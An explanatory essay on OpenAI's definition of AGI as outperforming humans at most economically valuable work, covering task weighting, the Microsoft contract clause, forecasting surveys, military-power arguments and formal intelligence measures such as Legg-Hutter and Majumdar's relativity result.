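# Defining general AI by economically valuable work: how the definition is tested and what it says about power

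## What does it mean to define general AI by economically valuable work?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a hypothetical AI system that could match people across the great majority of mental tasks. Several companies are trying to build one but disagree about what would count. A much-quoted definition comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) uses an archived copy to show that the company has kept that wording since at least March 2019. Others have borrowed it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, uses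 a similar one as its main definition.

The Charter's phrase is an attempt at an operational definition, which specifies what to measure and what result meets it, without requiring anyone to settle whether a machine understands anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind recommend this general approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They favor defining AGI by what a system can do rather than by its internal processes, because abilities are easier to measure and matter more for the effects on the world. OpenAI's definition differs by including economic value. Google's definition, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) presents alongside the Charter's, refers to "most cognitive tasks" and doesn't mention economic value.

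There is a good argument for defining general AI by economically valuable work, since paid work is work that somebody wanted done, and a definition tied to it measures something with visible consequences for society. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, accepts that argument but finds the Charter's definition only partly adequate. The paper grades definitions of AGI as low, partial or high on whether they can be tested, require breadth, are explicit about autonomy, name a clear standard of comparison, and keep a stable meaning over time. The Charter's definition gets "partial" on all five. These are one author's grades and no second rater has checked them, but the gaps are easy to find by reading the definition closely.

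### The phrase taken apart

OpenAI's Charter does not specify how independent a system must be to count as "highly autonomous." A program that takes a brief on Monday and delivers the finished project on Friday presumably fits the description better than one that needs a new instruction every ten minutes. Aguilera Briones observes that replacing a worker presupposes some independence, but that the definition does not specify whether work done under close prompting counts. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, jokes that OpenAI's definition would have described the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when farming made up 70 per cent of the world's work. The engine comes close to meeting the rest of the definition, but the autonomy requirement usefully excludes it, because a tractor needs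 a driver.

The phrase "outperform humans" needs a particular human to compare with, because people differ enormously in ability, as *Pathways to AGI* points out. Sarma and colleagues collect definitions that use the typical practitioner and others that use the best professional in each field, which is a much higher bar. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) choose a single well-educated adult and describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". This distinction makes the Charter's wording look odd, because no one person can do most of the economy's work. A system that met the Charter's definition would match a whole workforce, and so would have passed the level of any individual long before.

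The Charter also uses the plural "systems", so a thousand specialised programs, each good at one trade, might together meet the definition without any of them being general in the ordinary sense. People disagree about whether that should count. How the software is divided up matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a machine can cope with an unfamiliar problem, but much less to someone concerned about jobs.

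The definition also leaves out cost. AI Impacts' *Human-level AI* (2014) distinguishes human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost, and holds that the second is the one relevant to job displacement. A system that keeps better accounts than an accountant but costs fifty times as much outperforms the accountant without replacing anyone.

The natural reading of "economically valuable" work is work that people pay for. This excludes valuable unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children and cooking at home. It also covers roofing and dishwashing, which some users of the definition then remove. *AGI*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses a version restricted to non-physical work at an expert level. Aguilera Briones raises the deeper objection that economic value is not a property of minds. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap and runs all night, even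 if it thinks far less well, and it can equal human thought in fields that have no labour market.

### Most of what?

"Most" looks like the plainest word in the sentence and causes the most trouble. To apply it one needs a task distribution, meaning a set of tasks together with a weight for each, the weights summing to one. A task's weight is the share of the total that it counts for. Write *w* for the weight of a task, and let *s* be 1 if the system outperforms humans at that task and 0 if it does not. The system's score is then

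S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and "most" presumably means that S is greater than one half.

Test designers can easily find a list of tasks, and they often start with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks that make them up. Choosing weights for the tasks is harder, because there are several kinds to choose from. Designers could count each occupation equally, or weight it by its number of workers, its hours worked or its wage bill, which is employment multiplied by average pay. They could also use value added, which is the value of a sector's output minus the cost of the inputs it buys. A bakery that sells bread for $100 after spending $40 on flour and power has added $60. Value added summed over all sectors gives gross domestic product, or GDP, the standard measure of what a country produces in a year. A task distribution is market-weighted if its weights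 come from wages, prices or shares of GDP, and "economically valuable" suggests a distribution of this kind.

Whether an AI system meets the definition can depend on the choice of how to count work. For example, an invented economy might have 100 workers in five occupations, each its own sector, and an AI system that outperforms people in three of them.

| Occupation | Workers | Average pay | Wage bill | Value added | System outperforms people? |
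|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 10 | $150,000 | $1.50m | $1.8m | yes |
| Lawyer | 5 | $200,000 | $1.00m | $1.1m | yes |
| Accountant | 10 | $100,000 | $1.00m | $1.1m | yes |
| Shop assistant | 45 | $30,000 | $1.35m | $3.2m | no |
| Care worker | 30 | $35,000 | $1.05m | $1.3m | no |

The system covers 60 per cent of this economy by number of occupations, 59 per cent by wage bill, 47 per cent by value added and 25 per cent by headcount. The share by value added is lower than the share by wage bill because the shops also earn a good deal for the owners of their buildings and stock. The same system is therefore AGI by the first two measures but not by the other two.

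Jobs are also bundles of tasks, so the definition depends on whether it counts tasks or whole jobs. A system might outperform people at nine tenths of the tasks in every occupation and still be unable to hold any job, if every job needs the missing tenth. Experts' forecasts are very sensitive to this sort of wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task would seem to have most of what full automation requires.

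The definition also depends on which year's weights are used. Occupations grow and shrink, and automation lowers the price of the work it automates, so a definition that used each year's wages would keep shifting weight onto the work machines still could not do. The Charter does not specify a year, but some forecasters do so to avoid this problem. Aguilera Briones, for example, cites a threshold of more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025.

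### Factories, battle plans and job lists

The idea of judging general intelligence by useful work predates OpenAI. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, gave an early and very different version in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He considered consciousness irrelevant, along with any other ability the work did not require.

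Gubrud included military work in the definition because he held that people, more than materials or technology, limit the scale of a state's industrial production and military operations. Engineers get tired and go home, while soldiers make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". A general replacement for the human brain would remove those limits, and a government could then order its military into action without delay or refusal. He also expected wage labour to stop organising the world economy once such technology arrived, which would remove the prices that a market-weighted definition relies on.

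His wording also has a technical advantage. "Essentially any phase" requires a system to do nearly everything, so the weight given to each task matters little. Weights become decisive only when the requirement drops to "most".

The other ancestor is a civilian proposal by Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's early leaders. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and that people should welcome this. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the passage. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson expected colleagues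 to complain that this was far too difficult. He replied that humans do all of those things, so human-level AI must mean being able to do them too.

Nilsson printed a sample of 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, a list he puts at more than 1,500 jobs in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). The sample includes dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer, computer programmer and marriage counsellor. It has no soldier, intelligence analyst or diplomat, and the closest job to armed force is security guard. Measuring AI by the fraction of jobs it can do also gives each job a weight, though Nilsson did not present it that way. If each title counts once, geographers count as much as retail salespeople, who are vastly more numerous.

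The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, later ranked the employment test as the hardest of four candidate definitions. The other three were fooling judges in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and earning a university degree. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) also sketched how to run the employment test by drawing up a canonical list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and having the machine sit them all. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a weakness of such exams. Examiners designed them to tell human candidates apart or to judge a person's fitness for a task, so the results can mislead when the candidate is a machine. For example, a driving theory paper works partly because examiners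 can rely on a person who passes it to recognise a pedestrian. Similar tests have followed. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses his "economic Turing test" for recognising AGI in the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*. OpenAI's test GDPval covers about 44 occupations, by the count in the newsletter Import AI (2025).

OpenAI's 2018 definition lacks the military half of Gubrud's sentence. There is no sign that OpenAI's drafters worked from his paper and deleted the word, and their definition still includes military work, since soldiers and analysts are paid. But it counts that work only as another paid activity, valued at what it costs. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but the definition on the same page has no term that would identify such a use.

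### Could do, used for, earns

Even once the tasks and their weights are settled, one can read the definition as measuring what a system could do, what people use it for, or what it earns. Nilsson faced this choice early. He first required machines to perform the jobs, then decided it was enough to test whether they could, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The word "outperform" in the Charter also suggests ability.

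AI may be able to do a kind of work long before it is widely used for it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it reaches widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software can be adopted faster, as when ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* cautions against inferring effects from what seems feasible, citing a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. The same paper found limited evidence that AI had so far affected employment.

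METR lists other definitions based on earnings or economic growth, including $100 billion in profits, a figure from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, and world GDP growth of 10 per cent. Profit depends on competition as well as ability. If five companies sell equally good systems, the price will fall towards the cost of running them, and each company will earn less than a single seller would from the same system. A model that its developer never releases may earn nothing and still be the most capable in the world.

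That last case matters most to anyone worried about power. Sarma and colleagues warn that systems that meet no definition of AGI might still be dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion, and that such abilities can have consequences before wide deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone and warns of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, but he does not define AGI. Two months earlier, OpenAI had signed an agreement with the US Department of War, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*.

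A task is power-relevant if its performance affects who prevails in war, politics or strategic rivalry, whatever it pays. If the invented economy gains one military planner, paid $100,000 a year, the wage bill rises to $6 million and the planner's work accounts for 1.7 per cent of it. A system that scores 58 per cent without being able to plan a campaign would score 60 if it could plan brilliantly. That difference is about right for forecasting payrolls, but the score would be a poor guide to who wins the war, unless skill at the heavily weighted tasks brings planning skill with it or the wealth those tasks produce can buy victory in another way. This leaves open whether the tasks that markets weight heavily include the ones that decide who holds power.

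## What has the economic definition been used to decide?

For almost seven years, a version of the Charter's definition was part of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and billions of dollars came to depend on it. Forecasters have used similar definitions to predict when AGI will arrive, and policy analysts have used them to reason about the balance of power between states. A definition is only useful for these purposes if someone applying it could find that a system doesn't meet it.

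### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) needed the money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology.

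Brockman's announcement of the deal described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person could, rather than defining it by paid work. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item from The Verge, the contract repeats the Charter's definition almost word for word. However, it refers to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular, which makes it harder to argue that a thousand specialised programs would together qualify as AGI.

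The Information reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that OpenAI's board would have decided whether a system qualified as AGI. The definition doesn't specify which tasks the board should consider, how to weight them or what evidence to use. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

A 2023 agreement reportedly set a profit threshold for AGI. Willison quotes The Information's report of December 2024 that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to the work-based definition, so a system would have had to meet both conditions. The threshold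 makes commercial sense as protection for Microsoft, which could not lose its rights until OpenAI had systems that could generate enough profit to pay the early investors in full.

The evidence would now have included OpenAI's accounts and profit forecasts. In 2024 the answer was plainly no, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The phrase "ability to generate" was still open to dispute, because a system might be able to earn money that its owner has not yet earned.

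### The expert panel and the end of the clause

The companies changed the procedure in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business and Microsoft came to hold about 27 per cent of it. Under the new terms, set out in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so it had less to lose from a declaration than before.

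Microsoft still stood to lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts at about 20 per cent. That gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object. An outside panel is a sensible way to handle that conflict, but the companies did not explain how this one would work. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no public information about who would sit on it or what criteria they would apply. Nobody outside the companies could therefore have predicted on what grounds the panel might reject a declaration.

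Reuters compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, which let insurers pass disaster risk on to investors. After a hurricane in 2008, vague terms in one such bond led to a five-year legal fight over what it covered. Later bonds relied more on measures anyone could check, such as wind speed at a particular place. "Most economically valuable work" is more like the terms of the early bonds, since two honest experts could choose different weights and reach opposite conclusions.

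Both chief executives had little respect for the concept. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" in February 2025 for companies to award themselves an AGI milestone, and that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. Late that year, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't much noticed, but the remark had no contractual effect. In February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the definition and the process for judging whether it had been met were unchanged, and OpenAI kept paying Microsoft its share.

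That month Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and some journalists suspected that AGI was a condition of this deal too. Either an OpenAI stock market listing or a milestone that the companies redacted in their public filings would have obliged Amazon to pay the last $35 billion. GeekWire reports that Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". Amazon had paid in full by the end of July, although OpenAI had not gone public, and PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon gave no reason. The agreement also let Amazon buy the remaining shares at any time, so the payment is not evidence that anyone concluded that AGI had been reached.

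The Microsoft clause ended on 27 April 2026. Under the amended agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded from that phrase that the clause was gone. The companies removed it through negotiation, without announcing whether any system had met the definition.

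### What OpenAI declared in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He thought people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Headlines went further and reported that AGI had arrived.

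A reporter asked OpenAI's president, Brockman, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and gave his personal opinion that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". OpenAI itself made no declaration, and Android Authority likewise reported that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI.

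Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that a claim about an era is harder to disprove than a claim that Astra passed a test for AGI. He judges that the public evidence did not show Astra outperforming people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI itself mostly praised the model in other terms. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, a company post from five days later, Friar (2026) calls Astra "state-of-the-art" in professional work, among other areas. This ranks Astra against other AI systems, whereas the Charter's definition compares AI with people.

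### Dates that depend on the question

Small changes in wording can move forecasts of AGI by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, which would be full automation of labour. The median year by which researchers gave an even chance was 2047 for every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years.

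Neither cost nor slow adoption can explain the gap, because both questions required machines to be cheaper, and respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Both questions also excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. One possible explanation is that the researchers who received the occupations question had first estimated dates for particular jobs, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind.

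The answers were also unstable over time. A year earlier, the same questions had produced medians of 2060 and 2164. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) note that progress has repeatedly surprised the researchers surveyed, and advise treating those researchers' forecasts with caution. The survey is now best read as a record of what experts thought in 2023 and as evidence that a question's wording can change the forecasts it produces.

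Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where the public predicts future events, moved even further. Negele and colleagues describe its long-running AGI question as relatively demanding because the system must also have physical skills, such as assembling a scale model. In 2020 the median forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By late 2024 the forecasters gave it an even chance of arriving by 2031, 16 years before the survey's median for every task. A demanding definition therefore doesn't guarantee a late date, since the forecast also depends on who is asked and when.

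Neither group was forecasting the Charter's threshold. Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced, not when AI will do a given share of the economy's work. The survey question covered "every" task or occupation, while the Charter requires only "most", so anyone who expects machines to be better at every task by 2047 should expect them to be better at most tasks sooner.

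### From useful work to military power

In a December 2025 study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". They conclude that it could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or sooner. The study circulated again as a paper in May 2026.

The forecasts behind that window are about different things. They include the survey question about every task and the Metaculus question, which requires robotic skills. Others are about "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, which Negele and colleagues acknowledge is not identical to their own notion of AGI. They also omit the word "cognitive" when they state the 2030 to 2040 window, referring instead to "most economically valuable tasks", which would again include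 roofing and dishwashing. The window is a reasonable summary of expert opinion about very capable AI, but it is not a forecast of one defined threshold.

In its discussion of economic and military power, the study argues that human labour limits growth, and that machines could remove this limit if they could do all human work at lower cost. A country with such machines might outgrow its rivals and control their access to the technology. But the study defines AGI as matching people at most cognitive work, which is a much weaker condition than doing all work more cheaply, so a system could meet the definition without removing the limit.

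Advanced AI could help militaries analyze intelligence, manage complicated operations and make decisions better. It might also let them deploy large numbers of autonomous weapons, along with swarms of decoys to confuse the enemy. Some writers also expect automated research to produce new weapons faster than opponents can adapt. They compare the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technologically superior coalition overwhelmed Iraq's large army. Critics reply that Iraq's forces also suffered from poor training, low morale and international isolation.

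None of this follows from the definition alone. A real system could meet the definition and still be poor at planning a military campaign, like the system in the invented economy with the added military planner. The definition also leaves out physical work, such as building thousands of drones. The study discusses coups too, in which a leader might rely on AI systems for their unwavering loyalty, but a test of economic work would not measure loyalty.

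Negele and colleagues are cautious about these conclusions. They acknowledge that most research on AI and nuclear forces concerns advanced AI in general, and they think AGI would probably amplify the effects. They also note that technology has rarely shifted military advantage suddenly, and they warn against treating explosive growth or military upheaval as inevitable. Their case for preparing may well be sound, but it depends on what AI could do in laboratories, factories and armed forces, which the definition does not specify.

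### Which uses could have returned a "no"?

The $100 billion criterion offered the clearest way to conclude that general AI had not been achieved, and OpenAI's 2024 finances would not have met it. It was clear because it measured money, but this also meant that strong competition could have kept a company from meeting it even if its systems outperformed people at nearly everything.

The board and the expert panel could also have answered "no", but without published criteria, outsiders could not have told whether that answer was sound or arbitrary. The board belonged to a company that stood to gain from a "yes". Brockman's reference to an "AGI era" involved no test. The RAND Europe study uses the definition to describe a scenario for governments to plan for, not to test systems.

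The survey questions are stricter than they look, because a claim about every task is false if people remain better at even one, and nobody has to agree on how to weight the tasks. The Charter's definition uses "most" instead, so to show that a system falls short of it, somebody would have to calculate the system's weighted score across the economy's tasks. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published such a calculation while their contract depended on the answer.

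## Why does a claim of generality depend on the tasks chosen and their weights?

The word "most" in the Charter's definition requires a set of tasks and a weight for each. Computer scientists have also tried to define general intelligence without referring to any economy, culture or species, and their definitions need weights too, so the requirement isn't due to the Charter's concern with money. We can also use the mathematics to calculate how far the weights must change before a system stops counting as general.

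### Intelligence in every computable environment

The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. The paper condenses psychologists' definitions into one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turns that sentence into a formula.

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program, and an environment is whatever it acts on. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent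 player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern, because an environment can give rewards for whatever the tester cares about.

An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score;
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total;
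- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it;
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of program.

An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, while one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one millionth. The formula has the same form as the score S for economically valuable work. The weights may sum to less than one, but dividing each by their total would turn them into a task distribution without changing any agent's rank.

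### Simplicity takes the place of price

Legg and Hutter wrote that "we must weight some environments higher than others". There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving each the same weight, however small, would make the total infinite. They chose to give simpler environments more weight.

Their reason was Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Most people would call 10 the intelligent answer, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that on average rewards agents for reasoning this way. Their definition therefore sets its weights by simplicity, whereas a market-weighted definition sets them by price.

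The choice of weights strongly affects which agents score well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would outrank it. The measure includes every computable environment, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less. Only finitely many programs are that short, so almost all environments are more complex, and together they have little effect on the score.

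Weighting all possible problems equally would not help, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods then do equally well on average. Any assumption that helps with some problems hurts with others. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it weights environments unevenly. They are right, but this means that one agent can score higher than another on their measure only because the weights are uneven.

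The weights also depend on the programming language, because Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program for a particular "reference machine". Switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but even 20 extra bits divide a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents scored higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

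Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of weights can almost entirely determine an agent's Legg-Hutter score. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing, and they give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however well it does in every other environment. By similar methods, they show that an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score, while AIXI, a theoretical agent that ranks first if it uses the same machine as the measure, can come close to zero. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

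They designed these weights to cause problems, and they describe the machines behind them as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that programs for the chosen machine translate easily into programs for some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. Market weights have an advantage because statisticians can look up a country's wage bill, and nobody can redesign it to favour a particular system. But the wage bill shows what people pay for, and using it to measure generality requires a separate argument.

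### Goertzel leaves the weights open

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the Legg-Hutter measure as the prototype of a "weighted intelligence measure", a type that can use other weights. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, had already proposed a measure that leaves the weights open. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would suit humans and practical AI systems, which are general to some extent but also specialise in particular environments and goals. He called it "pragmatic general intelligence". Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives the formula as

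Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and periods of time T

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment and γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal within that environment. The term τ is 1 if T is a sensible period for judging the goal and 0 otherwise. Ten minutes, for example, is too short to judge a novelist. V is how well the agent is expected to achieve the goal in that time. Goertzel does not fix ν or γ, so the same agent can get many different scores depending on the weights the user chooses.

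Market prices are one way to set the weights ν and γ. Let ν be each type of workplace's share of all pay, and γ the share of pay within it that goes to each kind of work. In an invented example, if hospitals accounted for 8 per cent of all pay and a quarter of that went to nursing, hospital nursing would have a weight of 2 per cent. A defence ministry could instead base the weights on its own estimates of how much each theatre and mission affects the outcome of a war, and the same formula would then measure military usefulness. Goertzel's mathematics gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to the other.

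He also proposed an "efficient" version that divides an agent's achievements by the computing resources it uses. This works somewhat like an adjustment for cost, which the Charter's definition lacks.

Goertzel measures breadth separately from average performance, using entropy to measure how evenly an agent's success is spread across contexts. Suppose two agents use equal resources in four equally weighted contexts. A specialist scores 1 in one context and 0 in the other three, while a generalist scores 0.25 in all four. Both average 0.25, but the specialist's breadth is 0 bits and the generalist's is 2 bits, the maximum for four contexts.

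Goertzel's measure of breadth also uses weights, so it doesn't remove the need to argue about them. If the context that the specialist has mastered carries 97 per cent of the weight and the others carry 1 per cent each, the specialist's average rises to 0.97 and the generalist's breadth falls from 2 bits to about 0.24, even though neither agent has changed.

### One system, two verdicts

Angshul Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "this town is to the north". It must also specify a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. An agent's score is its expected performance on a task drawn at random from the distribution. For a finite list of tasks, this is the weighted average of its performance on each task.

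Majumdar requires an AGI to meet nine conditions, including learning quickly, benefiting from past experience and knowing how confident to be. Breadth is the condition closest to the Charter's "most". An agent has breadth if the tasks it performs well enough carry all but a share *d* of the total weight. If *d* is 10 per cent, it must perform well enough on tasks that together carry at least 90 per cent of the weight.

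He then proves that the same agent can pass under one distribution and fail under another. If an agent does better at one task than at another, the pass mark can be set between its two results. The agent then passes if all the weight is on the task it does better and fails if all the weight is on the other.

These distributions are extreme, and nobody would call an agent general for doing a single task. The proof uses them only for convenience, since the verdict can also reverse between two distributions that each contain thousands of tasks. The proof establishes the result for breadth but does not check all nine conditions. For example, an agent can do well at a task without having benefited from past experience.

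Majumdar proves a related result. The highest score an agent is guaranteed to reach under any weighting is its score on its worst task, because all the weight might fall on that task. An agent therefore passes under every possible weighting only if it passes every task.

He also calls it a category error to predict when AGI will arrive without specifying the distribution. That seems too strong for the Charter's definition, which narrows the choice of distribution. "Economically valuable" suggests weighting tasks by wage bill or value added, perhaps by hours or headcount, but not by program length. If a system passed under all the reasonable weightings, people could agree that it was AGI without agreeing on the weights. The system in the invented five-occupation economy did not pass under all of them.

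Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation, to argue that no program can always decide correctly from a system's code whether it is AGI. This matters less for practical testing, because once people agree on a finite list of tasks and their weights, anyone can run a system on those tasks with a time limit and add up the results.

### How much weight has to move?

It is more useful to know how much the weights must change to reverse a verdict than to know that some distribution reverses it. A reversal is not very worrying if it requires a distribution very different from the original.

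Let *f* be the share of the weight on tasks that the agent currently fails. It passes, so *f* is no larger than *d*. Now move a share *m* of the weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails. The failing share becomes *f* + *m*, and the verdict reverses when

f + m > d, or in other words m > d − f.

With *d* = 10 per cent and *f* = 4 per cent, moving just over 6 per cent of the weight is enough. Moving 6 per cent or less is not, because that can add at most 6 percentage points to the weight of any group of tasks. The only other requirement is that the set contains at least one task that the agent fails, so that weight can be moved to it.

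Majumdar's own theorem is less precise because it ignores how much weight the agent's current failures carry. It requires a shift larger than *d*, or just over 10 per cent in this example, which is enough to reverse the verdict even for an agent whose failures currently carry no weight. His proof moves weight evenly from every task to one that the agent fails. For the agent with *f* = 4 per cent, this method would need a shift of just over 6.25 per cent, slightly more than the minimum, because some of the weight comes from tasks the agent was already failing.

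Majumdar writes in the abstract, however, that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can stop an agent from being AGI. The theorem supports this only for an agent that is exactly at the limit. An agent that fails 4 per cent of the weight when the limit is 10 per cent still qualifies after any shift of 6 per cent or less. A verdict of "general" can therefore be quite secure, depending on the gap between *d* and *f*.

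If a system must outperform people at "most" work, it can fail at up to about half, so *d* is about 50 per cent. The system in the invented economy outperformed people at 59 per cent of the work by wage bill and failed at the other 41 per cent. Moving a little over 9 per cent of the total weight from the work it had mastered to shop and care work would therefore reverse the verdict. The verdict changed when value added replaced wage bills because the switch took 12 per cent of the total weight away from the three professions the system had mastered.

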